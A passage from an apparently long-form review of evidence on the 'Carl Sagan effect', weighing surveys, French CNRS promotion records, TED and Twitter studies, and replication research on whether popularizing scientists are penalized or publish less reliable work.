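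### Popular scientists on their own careers

For the 2016 *Scientific American* article, the neuroscientists Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik and the journalist Devin Powell asked popularizers about their own experience. The two scientists had a personal interest in the subject. At an annual review, Martinez-Conde's head of department had called her research output "stellar" but complained that her popular writing overshadowed it. She had published 13 academic papers and 29 popular articles that year. Macknik had been told in official feedback on a grant application to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, that he did too much science communication.

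These two incidents are better evidence than most of the interviews, because the person judging the work disapproved and gave publicity as a reason. But they don't show much harm, and Martinez-Conde and Macknik say their careers did not suffer overall.

They and Powell then contacted 190 scientists who were sought-after speakers, influential bloggers or bestselling authors, and 81 replied. Many said outreach had helped their careers, others described both gains and losses, and some described mainly losses. Scientific American did not print a count for each group. The primatologist Frans de Waal said he generally learned of colleagues' complaints from friends, since "a lot of this happens behind your back". Dennis Hong, a roboticist in Los Angeles, was a celebrity in South Korea but kept quiet about it in the United States, where he thought a researcher who was always on television would not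 be seen as a true researcher.

The worst case was a scientist given the pseudonym Roger Smith. He published a major discovery in *Science*, the *New York Times* and other media covered it, and his TED talk drew hundreds of thousands of views. His grant applications then began to fail. He recalled that anonymous reviewers had referred to his "very well publicized" or "overexposed" work. He turned down a second TED talk and closed his laboratory to the press. *The “Carl Sagan effect”* (2018), a blog post, quotes an academic paper that Martinez-Conde published on the same inquiry, in which a man who is evidently Smith says he has had 25 grants rejected since the discovery appeared.

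Twenty-five rejections are not conclusive evidence of prejudice, since most grant applications fail. If each application had a 20 percent chance of success, independently of the others, a scientist would lose 25 in a row about once in 260 attempts. With a 10 percent chance, it would happen about once in 14, and at least one of 81 prolific applicants would probably have such a run without any prejudice. Real applications are also not independent, since people resubmit the same idea to similar reviewers. The reviewers' remarks are therefore better evidence than the number of rejections. A reviewer who writes "overexposed" is objecting to something other than the science, although Smith recalled the wording from memory and didn't supply the rest of the reviews.

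An informal survey of successful popularizers can show that such things happen, but it is a poor guide to how often. Everyone contacted had carried on long enough to become well known. A young astronomer who gave up her blog after a warning from her supervisor would not have been on the list, nor would a scientist who failed to get tenure and left research. Leaving these people out makes popularizing look safer than it is. On the other hand, 109 of the 190 people contacted did not reply, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would make popularizing look more dangerous than it is. The survey also had no comparison group. Obscure scientists also lose grants and hear that colleagues have been rude about them, so popularizers may be blaming their public work for setbacks they would have had anyway.

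Scientists who expect disapproval can also avoid it by hiding their public work. *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage* drew on interviews with 13 winners and finalists of an American award for early-career scientists' public engagement, and on a survey completed by 71 of the 221 other applicants. The interviewees produced more research than they otherwise needed to, and were selective in telling their institutions and colleagues about their public work. This selectiveness probably protects them, but it also means that some colleagues never learn that a researcher they respect is a popularizer, and continue to judge popularizers by those who are open about it.

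### The advice to wait for tenure

Some famous popularizers advised younger scientists to wait until they had tenure before following them, though Martinez-Conde, Macknik and Powell had expected them to be encouraging. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and published *Thinking, Fast and Slow* in 2011, said an assistant professor who wrote books for a general audience would probably not get tenure "because you're not serious". Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist who wrote *Stumbling on Happiness*, said he had begun popular writing in 2000 as a tenured full professor and would not advise anyone to start earlier in their career.

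Kahneman was partly predicting what tenure committees would do. But he also argued that fame should come from scientific publications, which comes close to endorsing the rule, and he was a senior professor whose opinion a committee might ask for. He is one of the few named scientists in this literature to state the norm as his own view. He objected to popular fame coming before a scientific reputation, since he plainly had nothing against popular books by people who had already made their names.

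The advice is reasonable for a cautious academic, since tenure decides whether she keeps her job and she can write the book later. But Kahneman and Gilbert had both waited, so neither had tried the alternative. Junior professors also don't seem to avoid outreach altogether. In Ecklund and colleagues' sample, 71 percent of faculty still working towards tenure did some, against 69 percent of those who had it. They also cite earlier research in which outreach had a small positive effect on promotion. However, the advice was mainly about bestsellers, which are much more conspicuous than outreach such as school visits.

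This caution could explain why popularizers tend to be older, as Diamond argued. A disproportionate number of the few junior scientists who ignore the advice may have already decided to leave research, and their departure would seem to confirm the warning. *Scientific American* adds that women and ethnic minorities are scarcer in the senior ranks, so a rule that only senior scientists may speak keeps more of them out of public view. Meanwhile, some minority scientists feel pressure from their universities to appear in public whether they want to or not. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz described this as an additional job they have to do because of their background.

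### Do scientists overestimate the disapproval?

Scientists often report that their colleagues disapprove of going public, but few admit to disapproving themselves, so they may be mostly wrong about each other. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. An early example is a survey of Syracuse University students, published in 1931. Most white fraternity members said privately that they had no objection to admitting students from racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. Each seems to have taken the others' votes as a sign of what they really wanted, and then misled them in turn by voting the same way.

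The hiring committee made the same kind of mistake when it turned down the podcasting physicist for fear that colleagues would mind, though they didn't. Such a mistake can persist when people stay silent. If professors all respect a colleague's popular book but avoid mentioning it at her promotion meeting, each may take the silence as proof that the others think the book frivolous. She notices the silence too and advises her students not to write books.

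The largest relevant survey found a gap between how much scientists value public engagement and how much they think their colleagues do. In May and June 2018, Kathleen Rose, Ezra Markowitz and Dominique Brossard invited more than 100,000 science faculty at land-grant universities, American public institutions with a long tradition of serving their surrounding communities, and analysed 6,242 replies from 46 institutions. *Land-grant faculty prioritize public engagement, but feel isolated* (Hamilton, 2020) reports that a little over half of the respondents said public engagement was very important to them, but only 23 percent thought it was very important to their colleagues. Brossard's interpretation was that in this position you "feel isolated, even if you're not".

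She may be right, but the survey can't rule out that the respondents really were in a minority. Ferguson points out in *Scientists want to get out of the lab and into public engagement* that faculty who valued engagement may have been more likely to reply. The replies analysed amounted to only about 6 percent of the number of people invited. Even if just 23 percent of all the faculty thought engagement very important, they would make up 53 percent of the replies, the figure Ferguson gives, if they were a little under four times as likely as everyone else to fill in the form. In that case there would be no pluralistic ignorance, and the respondents who doubted their colleagues' enthusiasm would have been correct. Of those who replied, 98 percent had done some public engagement in the past year. By comparison, about a quarter of the British researchers in 2005 had done nothing or had only helped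 at an open day, though the two surveys counted activities differently.

People also tend to describe themselves generously. A professor who knows that universities are supposed to value the public may tick "very important" for himself and answer more frankly about his department. And respondents had to give one answer for all their colleagues, so a middling answer about a nearly evenly split department is hardly mistaken.

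Valuing public engagement is also different from respecting the people who do it. A chemist may consider engagement very important and still look down on a colleague who does it on television, while another may consider it a waste of her own time and have no opinion of those who enjoy it. Rose and her colleagues measured whether faculty thought others cared about engagement, which is at best a rough substitute for whether they thought others would look down on them for doing it.

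Scientists don't always think their colleagues care less than they do about communicating with the public. In the survey *Scientists' Prioritization of Communication Objectives for Public Engagement*, members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science reported how highly they ranked five aims of communicating online, such as defending science or exciting people about it. They thought their colleagues' priorities were fairly similar to their own. But scientists can agree on what communication is for and still have contempt for people who do it too often.

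Open science, the practice of publishing data, computer code and research plans for others to check, offers a closer parallel. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* asked researchers to estimate what share of their discipline did these things, then compared the estimates with the share who reported having done them. In every discipline, researchers underestimated how many colleagues had posted data or code. This is a cleaner test because it asked researchers about the same concrete act for their colleagues and themselves, although enthusiasts may again have been overrepresented. The result makes pluralistic ignorance about outreach more plausible but does not show that it exists.

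Even if scientists do overestimate the disapproval, it is uncertain how much this affects what they do. Researchers have mostly studied the matter with the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people will do from their attitudes, their confidence that they can do it, and social norms, meaning their sense of what others do or approve of. Ellen Poliakoff and Thomas Webb applied it to scientists' public engagement in 2007. In their study and several later ones, attitudes and confidence helped to predict engagement. But *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage* and *Perceived behavioral control as a moderator* both review the research and conclude that results for social norms have been inconsistent. So a scientist who enjoys giving talks may give them whatever she imagines her colleagues think. The questions may also have been too crude, since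 they usually ask about "colleagues" in general and a scientist may care only about those who will vote on her promotion.

### What German professors want their colleagues to do

Some of the best evidence of scientists' own opinions comes from Germany. *Academics' Attitudes Toward Engaging in Public Discussions* (Püttmann, Ruhose and Thomsen, 2022) reports a survey of 4,091 tenured professors there in late 2020. They were asked whether academics in their own discipline should become less or more involved in public discussions, and the answers ranged from "much less" to "much more". The question was about what professors wanted their colleagues to do, although people sometimes describe the study as measuring professors' own willingness to speak out. This makes it more useful here, because professors who thought that public appearances were for failed researchers would presumably not want more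 of them.

Support for more involvement was high. The researchers also divided the professors at random into five groups, one of which received only the plain question. The others first read one of these pieces of information:

| What the professors read | Effect on support for more involvement |
|---|---|
| Nearly all German states have made knowledge transfer a legal duty of universities | Lower |
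| 67 percent of the public want decisions about research to depend mainly on its contribution to solving society's problems | Lower |
| 75 percent of the public think academics are right to speak out when politicians ignore research | No clear change |
| One well-known virologist had received death threats and another had been sued | Lower, especially among younger and female professors |

The professors apparently liked the idea of colleagues speaking in public but disliked being told that it was expected of them. Reminders of the danger from angry members of the public also reduced their support, but these reminders did not mention danger from other scientists.

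Püttmann and colleagues did not run the experiment that would test pluralistic ignorance, which is to tell some professors how many of their colleagues approve and see whether those professors then speak in public more often. The survey also took place at an unusual time, the autumn of 2020, when virologists were on the news every night. The question followed a passage telling respondents that science had become more relevant to public opinion and politics outside crises as well. About 11 percent of the professors contacted gave usable answers. The phrase "public discussions" covers both explaining a virus and demanding a lockdown, and colleagues may regard these differently.

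### Whether attitudes have changed

Older and younger scientists seem to differ, particularly about social media. *Engagement present and future* (Howell, Nepper and colleagues, 2019) compared graduate students with faculty in the biological and physical sciences at one American research university. Both groups largely favoured public engagement, but the students were less likely to think that social media took too much time and more likely to think it appropriate to discuss controversial science there. Chris Gunter, a professor at Emory University, told *Scientific American* that people had dismissed her use of Twitter as a waste of time, although a discussion there had led to a paper in *Nature*.

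This could mean that attitudes will soften as the older generation retires. It could also mean that students haven't yet learned what their profession expects, and Howell and colleagues say training might lead them to adopt the faculty's views. Someone would have to question the same people again ten years later to find out which explanation is right.

More recent surveys suggest that young scientists want to do public work but don't think it is valued much. *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents who did outreach and answered the extra questions about it did not feel adequately valued for it. Lack of recognition was a main reason for not doing outreach. *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics* (2026) cites a survey in which 84 percent of early-career researchers were motivated to engage with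 the public, but says that this work is rarely if ever a significant factor in job searches, performance evaluations or funding.

The young physicists mostly complain of indifference. That is unpleasant for someone who has given up her weekends to give public talks, but a committee can ignore the talks without penalizing her for them or thinking badly of her.

Some researchers still fear a bad reaction, though. In *Motivations and Barriers to Communicating Software Engineering Research* (2026), the early-career researchers associated public communication with recognition and career development, but also with social anxiety and negative reactions. Colleagues may suspect that scientists who seek attention are mainly promoting themselves, as some of the British interviewees had sensed in 2005. In survey results from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), scientists who worked at universities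 rated "strengthening my own professional reputation" lowest among their goals for communicating, at 38 out of 100, compared with 89 for getting policymakers to use scientific evidence. These ratings may understate the motive, since few people admit to vanity on a questionnaire. Students rated it 43 and senior scientists 32, perhaps because senior scientists have already established their reputations.

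## Whether popularizers publish less and are promoted less

Papers and promotions are easier to count than opinions, so researchers have tested the output claim and the penalty claim more thoroughly than the belief claim. Several teams have since looked beyond Sagan's own publication list and compared thousands of scientists who popularize with thousands who don't. On average the popularizers publish at least as much, and French data on promotions show no sign of a penalty. Both results are fairly solid for ordinary outreach such as public talks, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of fame.

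### The French records

The CNRS, France's national research agency, employed about 11,000 scientists in the mid-2000s. Each had to file an annual report that included any activities for a non-specialist public, and more than 90 percent did so on time. Jensen and colleagues obtained the reports for 2004 to 2006 and matched them to publication records. They left out the social sciences, which citation databases covered poorly, and particle physics, for which they had too few records. They also dropped anyone whose publication list looked wrong, usually because it combined the work of several people with the same name. That left 3,659 scientists.

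These reports avoid one problem with questionnaires, which is that scientists who are enthusiastic about outreach are more likely to return them. But the scientists still described their own activities, and hardly anyone checked. Some may have left out a television appearance for fear of what a committee would think.

Of the 3,659 scientists, 41 percent had popularized at least once in the three years. Jensen and colleagues compared them with the rest using the h-index divided by career length. Popularizers did not have a lower average in any field. In the life sciences they averaged 0.81 and the others 0.75, which after twenty years means an h-index of about 16 against 15. The gap was similar in the physical sciences (0.73 to 0.68) and a little larger in Earth sciences and astrophysics (0.77 to 0.69). In engineering and chemistry popularizers were ahead by only 0.02 and 0.01, which could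 easily be chance.

Jensen and colleagues' data also gave CNRS scientists no good reason to take popularizing as a sign of weak research. If public work were for people who are "not good enough" for research, the weakest quarter of researchers should popularize more than the rest. The share who popularized was 39.4 percent in the weakest quarter and 41.4 percent among everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. When researchers were ranked by papers per year, the weakest quarter popularized clearly less than the rest (35.7 percent against 42.6).

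The type of activity made more difference than the field:

| Activity | h-index per career year, those who did it | Those who didn't | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.82 | 0.70 | Very unlikely |
| Radio or television | 0.81 | 0.70 | Very unlikely |
| Public talks | 0.75 | 0.70 | Unlikely |
| School talks | 0.73 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Websites | 0.73 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Open days | 0.68 | 0.71 | Yes |

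The scientists who received the most public attention therefore had the best records, which is the opposite of the claim that popularizers publish less. Journalists choose whom to interview, but almost anyone in a laboratory can volunteer for its open day.

The reports also bear on Diamond's impression that evolutionary biology welcomes popularizers more than chemistry, mathematics or astronomy does. About 62 percent of CNRS scientists who worked on biodiversity and evolution had popularized, against 35 percent of chemists and 33 percent of mathematicians, so he may have been right about those fields. But the figure for astronomers was 70 percent, and 14 percent of them had done it ten times or more. Astronomers may get more invitations because the public likes astronomy, and scientists can still look down on famous popularizers in a field where many of them popularize.

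### Rank and age

Senior scientists at the CNRS popularized more than junior ones and also had higher h-indexes. To separate seniority from h-index, Jensen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the odds of popularizing (the chance of doing it divided by the chance of not doing it) changed with h-index, holding constant rank, age, sex, subdiscipline and whether the scientist also taught or worked with industry. A coefficient of *b* means that each extra unit of a characteristic multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*.

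The coefficient on the h-index was 0.002 for popularization in general, so ten extra points of h would raise the odds of popularizing by about 2 percent, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The coefficient was 0.037 for work with the press and −0.033 for open days, so ten extra points would raise the odds of press work by about 45 percent and lower the odds of taking part in open days by about 28 percent.

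When Jensen and colleagues left out rank, the h-index again became a strong predictor of popularizing, probably because good publications lead to promotion and promotion leads to invitations. Research directors and junior scientists differ a lot in how often people ask them to speak, but directors with different h-indexes hardly differ, except in how often newspapers ask them.

The comparison within ranks also gives a rough check on the penalty claim. If promotion committees demanded a better record from popularizers than from other candidates, directors who popularize should have higher h-indexes than other directors. For popularization in general, scientists of the same rank and age showed no such difference. This is only mild evidence against a penalty, because many directors may have started popularizing after their promotion and never faced the higher standard. Scientists who worked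 with the press did have higher h-indexes than others of their rank. Committees may have held them to a higher standard, but a simpler explanation is that reporters seek out eminent scientists.

Popularizing was less closely related to age than Diamond supposed when he described popularizers as older. The share of CNRS scientists who popularized was between 44 and 49 percent in every age group, and among scientists of the same rank it fell with age. It rose with rank, from 44 percent in the most junior rank to 58 percent in the most senior.

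British researchers showed the same pattern. Bauer and Jensen (2011), in *The mobilization of scientists for public engagement*, reanalysed the Royal Society's 2005 survey and found that the odds of doing any public engagement were nearly five times as high for senior researchers as for their juniors. Neither being over 40 nor working in a department with the top grade in the government's assessment of research quality made a clear difference.

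### Promotions at the CNRS

CNRS scientists have to apply to become research directors. Jensen and colleagues had data on 586 candidates, 179 of whom were promoted. They compared popularizers with other candidates of similar age, field and h-index, which is necessary to test whether popularizers are penalized.

Popularizers were slightly more likely to be promoted than the others. The coefficient was 0.4, enough to raise a 30 percent chance of promotion to about 39 percent, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5. The result is compatible with anything from a penalty that cuts the odds of promotion by a little under a tenth to a bonus that more than doubles them, so a serious penalty for ordinary popularizing is unlikely.

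Most of the apparent bonus came from the life sciences, the only one of five fields in which it was significant. Even if popularizing had no effect, at least one of the five fields would look significant by chance more than a fifth of the time. The estimate for Earth sciences and astrophysics, which included Sagan's own subject, was negative, but that could also be chance. Popularizing had no clear effect on the next promotion up, which had 376 candidates and 67 successes. The h-index predicted success at both stages. Jensen later analysed CNRS careers over more years and, according to Bauer and Jensen, again found popularization largely neutral.

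Committees may hardly have noticed the outreach. The application form gave candidates nine lines to summarize twenty years of it. In 2005 the agency's director had written to all its scientists that evaluators should give popularization as much importance as research, but evaluators evidently gave it far less.

CNRS scientists also generally have permanent posts, so an unsuccessful candidate can apply again. Kahneman and Gilbert were thinking of American tenure decisions, where much more is at stake. The French data include only the 586 people who applied for promotion, so they omit any popularizers who never applied because they expected the committee to be hostile.

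A more serious limitation is that almost none of these people were famous, so the results would have been much the same even if committees had rejected every famous candidate. Jensen and colleagues counted scientists as active if they had done a single activity in three years, such as helping at a laboratory open day. Only 4 percent of all CNRS scientists were "very active", meaning ten or more activities in three years, and many of those were social scientists, whom the comparisons left out. If the candidates for promotion were typical of their fields, perhaps a dozen of the 586 were very active. Even a physicist who visited a school every three or four months could have reached that level.

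### Why popularizers have better records

Jensen and colleagues thought that popularizers probably had better records for several reasons. One is that journalists and the organizers of public events want eminent people, so the scientists they ask already have strong records. This fits the table of activities, because the gap was large for press and broadcasting but absent for open days and school visits, where scientists mostly offer to take part.

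More recent evidence supports it too. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) examined 20.9 million papers published from 2012 to 2019. News outlets covered only 3.3 percent of them. Papers in the most-cited tenth of their field were 3.8 times as common among the covered papers as among all papers. The top fifty universities produced 21 percent of all papers and received 31 percent of citations, but 43 percent of news coverage. A university's rank predicted coverage even among papers with similar citation counts, so reporters seem to respond to prestige as well as the research.

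Another explanation is that some people do more of everything, which Jensen and colleagues called having an "active personality". About 20 percent of the scientists in the sample popularized, taught and worked with industry, compared with the roughly 14 percent expected if the three activities were unrelated, although CNRS scientists have no duty to teach. Those who did all three also had higher h-indexes for their career length than the rest (0.75 versus 0.70). A less flattering explanation is that some people are good at selling their work to journalists and to the colleagues who referee and cite it.

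Activities can overlap and still compete for a scientist's time, though Jensen and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that they don't. People with expensive cars also tend to have expensive houses, because some people have more money, even though nobody can spend the same money on both. Similarly, energetic scientists may do more research and more outreach than their colleagues, even if each of them would publish more without the outreach.

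Seniority could also produce the pattern because of how laboratories divide their work. The sociologist Terry Shinn, who studied a French physics laboratory for several years, found that junior scientists there mostly worked on particular experiments, while senior ones spent their time on general questions and on contacts outside the laboratory. General questions are easier to explain to the public than the details of one experiment. Senior scientists also have teams, as Sagan did, that keep producing papers with their names on them while they work in television.

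The remaining possibility is that outreach improves research, perhaps because questions from outsiders give scientists new ideas or contacts. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* cites the CNRS result as evidence that public engagement benefits the scientists who do it. Jensen and colleagues doubted that this benefit was the main cause of the result. The timing also counts against it, because an h-index reflects papers from a whole career, and most of those papers must have appeared before the activities of 2004 to 2006. The scientists may have been popularizing for years already, but the annual reports for those years can't show whether the public work or the good record came first.

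### How a penalty could hide

If strong researchers are more likely to popularize, popularizers can do better on average than their colleagues even if popularizing hurts each of their careers. Suppose a university has 100 strong researchers and 100 weaker ones. The strong ones publish six papers a year and have an 80 percent chance of promotion, while the weaker ones publish three and have a 30 percent chance. Popularizing reduces anyone's output by one paper a year and, because the promotion committee dislikes it, lowers their chance of promotion by ten percentage points. Sixty of the strong researchers popularize anyway, since their prospects remain good, but only ten of the weaker ones do.

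| Group | Number | Papers a year | Promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, popularize | 60 | 5 | 42 (70%) |
| Strong, don't popularize | 40 | 6 | 32 (80%) |
| Weaker, popularize | 10 | 2 | 2 (20%) |
| Weaker, don't popularize | 90 | 3 | 27 (30%) |
| All popularizers | 70 | 4.6 | 44 (63%) |
| All others | 130 | 3.9 | 59 (45%) |

If they had not popularized, the popularizers would together have published 70 more papers a year and won seven more promotions. They still publish more and are promoted more often than the scientists who don't popularize, so a researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the Sagan effect was a myth.

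A regression can detect the penalty if it includes a good measure of each researcher's strength, but the h-index is a rough one. A committee also reads the papers and asks other scientists' opinions, so it may see strengths that citations miss. If popularizers have more of those strengths, the regression will understate the penalty. Also, if outreach takes time away from research, a popularizer with the same h-index as an obscure colleague has reached it in fewer hours. She is probably the better researcher, and a fair committee might prefer her.

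The more strongly research ability affects who popularizes, the larger the penalty that selection can mask. In the invented university, strong researchers are six times as likely to popularize as weaker ones. At the CNRS, the weakest quarter popularized almost as often as everyone else. If 42 of the strong researchers and 39 of the weaker ones in the invented university popularized, 46 percent of popularizers would win promotion against 54 percent of the others, and the penalty would be obvious. So selection is not a very convincing explanation for how a penalty on ordinary outreach could go unseen, unless it works through qualities that the h-index doesn't capture. It is more plausible for press and television, where the CNRS scientists who took part had much better records than those who didn't.

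Selection can also make popularizing look harmful. *Astrophysicists on Twitter* (2014) compared how often a group of astrophysicists tweeted with their publications from 2008 to 2012. Those who tweeted more had fewer papers and fewer citations. The correlation between tweeting and citation rate was −0.43, where −1 would mean that the ranking by tweets exactly reversed the ranking by citations. The most productive member of the group had written 112 papers and tweeted about once every four days.

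Many of the heaviest tweeters published little because they had become science communicators or outreach officers, and research was no longer their main job. Their low output doesn't show that popularizing science makes researchers publish less, although colleagues who remember them as researchers might blame Twitter. The number of tweets was also a poor measure of fame. One well-known scientist in the group had written fewer than 50 tweets but had almost 200,000 followers.

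### Other countries and social media

The positive relationship also appears outside France. In *Academic staff and public communication*, Bentley and Kyvik (2011) used a survey of university staff in thirteen countries, including Argentina, Germany, Malaysia and the United States. They counted the articles each person had written for newspapers and magazines from 2005 to 2007. Only a minority had written any, but those people had published more research and held higher rank than the rest. The relationship between popular and scientific publishing was positive in every country and every academic field.

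That consistency makes it unlikely that the CNRS result was peculiar to French administration. Writing a newspaper article is also a better sign of visibility than taking part in an open day. But selection could affect the results in all thirteen countries, since editors everywhere presumably prefer professors to postdoctoral researchers. And because the survey covered university staff, it would have missed anyone who had already lost their job because of their popular writing.

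In a frequently cited American study, *Building Buzz* (2014), Liang and colleagues surveyed nanoscientists and concluded that talking to reporters and being mentioned on Twitter "can contribute to" a scholar's scientific impact. The 241 respondents were all highly cited and worked at elite institutions, according to Social Science Space's *Building Buzz Really Is a Good Career Move* (2014). Those who talked to reporters had higher h-indexes, as did those whose work was mentioned on Twitter. The link between talking to reporters and h-index was stronger among scientists who were also mentioned on Twitter. Liang and colleagues had expected nearly any kind of outreach to go with a higher h-index, but blogging and talking to non-scientists did not.

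The causal explanation is hard to believe, at least for Twitter. Twitter began in 2006, and many of these scientists must have built up much of their h-index before then. People probably tweet about them because they are already well known. A randomized trial, *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, also fits this explanation.

The team's accounts of the study also differed a little from its findings. Team member Dominique Brossard told the Nelson Institute (2014) that scientists who both talk to reporters and tweet about their research are more likely to be cited than those who do only one. But the relevant measure was whether a scientist was mentioned on Twitter, which can happen to someone who has never had an account. The American Ceramic Society quotes the team as drawing a different lesson, that the most successful people in a field are also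 good at reaching people outside academia and that others should emulate them. However, if scientists attract reporters because they are already successful, a young chemist who copies the habits of famous chemists may take on extra work without becoming more successful.

Yang and colleagues used a much larger sample, matching 477,000 scientists to Twitter accounts that had posted about research papers. They compared each scientist's citations with the average for the same field and cohort. Even those with few followers had about five times the average, and those with the most followers had about fifteen times. Within this group, scientists with more followers were also cited more, the opposite of what *Astrophysicists on Twitter* found. The larger study's result is more likely to hold for scientists in general.

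A ratio of five to one still exaggerates how good the tweeting scientists were. Any large database of authors includes many people who wrote one or two papers as students and then left research, and they pull the average down. Someone who tweets about papers under a recognizable name has probably stayed in science. Comparing the tweeting scientists with other working scientists of the same rank would probably show a much smaller gap. Tweeting is also unlikely to have made anyone's work five times as influential, so most of the difference must come from which scientists join Twitter.

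### Famous scientists

Very few studies look at scientists with fame comparable to Sagan's, but the COVID-19 pandemic gave some scientists that kind of fame. In *When scientific experts come to be media stars*, researchers counted how often eight leading Italian newspapers mentioned each scientist in their 2020 and 2021 articles on the pandemic. Just 25 people accounted for half of the articles that mentioned any scientist.

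Among those 25, the h-index was barely correlated with the amount of coverage (0.06), and the correlation was −0.17 in articles specifically about science and technology. The h-indexes ranged from 192, for the American government infectious-disease scientist Anthony Fauci, to 0, for an emergency official. The newspapers favoured people who held an official post, had been in the news before or could explain things usefully at short notice.

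With only 25 people, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.34 and 0.45, so the data can't rule out that fame and research quality were inversely related, or that newspapers wanted the best researchers. The comparison also includes only famous scientists, so it doesn't show whether they were better or worse researchers than the thousands of Italian scientists whom nobody interviewed. Their median h-index was 39, which is respectable for a senior medical researcher and suggests that few of them were failures. *Pandem-icons*, a study of sixteen countries in 2020, found that the scientists who became visible largely resembled visible scientists of the past in age, gender and credibility, and commented outside their expertise only to a limited extent.

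Following the same people before and after they became visible would remove much of the selection problem, but none of these comparisons does so. Sugimoto, Thelwall and colleagues (2013), in *Scientists Popularizing Science*, did this for academics who had given TED talks, short filmed lectures that can reach millions. TED had evidently invited people who were already successful. The study identified 206 such academics and established the rank of 183, of whom 134 were full professors and only five were assistant professors. Their papers had received more than three times the world average number of citations for their specialities.

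Sugimoto and colleagues then compared citations before and after each speaker's first talk, measuring each year's citations as a share of all those the person had received. For the 32 academics who first spoke in 2009, the typical share was 7.0 percent in the year before the talk, 8.5 percent in the year after and 7.4 percent in the year after that. The share also barely changed for the 28 who first spoke in 2008. Only the 18 who first spoke in 2007 showed a large increase, from 7.0 percent in the year before the talk to 14.2 percent four years after it, and their citations had already been rising before the talk.

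So the talks don't seem to have affected the speakers' citations much. Sugimoto and colleagues suggest that TED may do nothing for a scientist's reputation among colleagues, or that the extra attention and colleagues' suspicion of it may cancel out. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The groups were small, and the study didn't compare the speakers with similar professors who hadn't given TED talks. Any damage to a scientist's reputation would also be slow to show up in citations, since other scientists go on citing a good paper for years whatever they think of its author.

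Citation counts also would not show lost grants like those the pseudonymous Roger Smith reported after his TED talk. Sugimoto and colleagues did not study grants or tenure, and the CNRS data include neither. If reviewers had rejected all of a TED speaker's grant applications in 2009, his earlier papers could still have been cited at the usual rate in 2011.

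## Whether the research of visible scientists is worse

The second half of the output claim is that visible scientists do less reliable research. Paper and citation counts don't measure reliability, since a well-cited finding can still be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested the claim directly by repeating studies by famous scientists and by similar but obscure ones. The closest evidence is about papers that attracted media coverage, which, in psychology at least, do look less reliable than other papers.

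### Psychology papers in the news

A finding replicates if other researchers repeat the study and get much the same result. Repeating a psychology study takes about 300 days on average, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*, so researchers have repeated only a small fraction. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a computer model to estimate how likely other findings were to replicate. They took papers whose studies had already been repeated, removed statistics such as sample sizes, and trained the model to predict from the remaining words which findings had replicated. They then used it to score the chance of replication for 14,126 papers published in six leading psychology journals between 2000 and 2019. The average score was 0.42.

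Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023) calls media attention the biggest correlate of replication failure among the published studies it covers, but doesn't say how strong the correlation is. Yang attributed it to reporters' preference for surprising findings, which earlier research had found less likely to replicate.

By contrast, researchers who had published more and been cited more over their careers tended to write papers with higher scores. The prestige of their universities made no difference.

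Even if papers covered in the news replicate less often than others, the scientists who wrote them may be as reliable as their peers. Suppose that each of 100 psychologists writes nine ordinary papers, which each have a 50 percent chance of replicating, and one surprising paper, which has a 20 percent chance. Reporters cover only the surprising papers of fifty of them. About 20 percent of the covered papers will replicate, against 48 percent of the others. But the fifty psychologists in the news are as reliable as the other fifty, since on average 47 percent of each psychologist's papers will replicate.

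The scores are also rough. Kellogg Insight puts the model's accuracy at about 75 percent, but Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) list it as 68 percent in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, a critical letter to the journal that published the study. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* analysed a similar pool of 190 repeated studies, of which only 80 had replicated. Always predicting failure in that pool would have been right about 58 percent of the time.

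Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found 37 duplicates among the 388 training papers. Duplicates can inflate a model's accuracy if one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, but they seem to have done little harm here, since a cleaned-up version of the model got 70 percent right. Writing style is a more serious problem. When they rebuilt the model, its scores rose with the number of nouns in a paper and fell with the number of named entities, such as people and places. Style may be a real clue to reliability, since *The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024) found that a paper's text helps to predict replication even after allowing for many facts about the study and its authors. But if journalists prefer papers with a livelier style, and the model gives that style low scores, the papers they cover would score badly even if their findings were just as sound.

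Medical research gives some support to Yang's explanation without depending on a model. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* checked studies in the news against later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The meta-analyses confirmed 48.7 percent of them overall, including 34 percent of initial findings and 56.3 percent of later studies of the same questions. Newspapers preferred initial findings and never covered one that had found no association. Early medical findings are often not confirmed, whether or not anyone reports them, so newspapers may end up with unreliable research by looking for what is new. They also concentrate on very few studies. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* examined coverage of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in the 1990s and found that ten of 47 publications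 accounted for 223 of 347 newspaper articles.

Some fields show the opposite pattern. *Visualization toolkits for enriching meta-analyses* found that cancer biology studies that replicated fully had more online attention than those that replicated partly or not at all. *Scientific clickbait* examined genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome for variants linked to a trait. Studies with larger samples got more coverage, and these are generally more trustworthy, although sample size mattered less in later years. Studies of intelligence, coffee and alcohol got much more attention than their sample size and journal would predict.

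### Retracted papers

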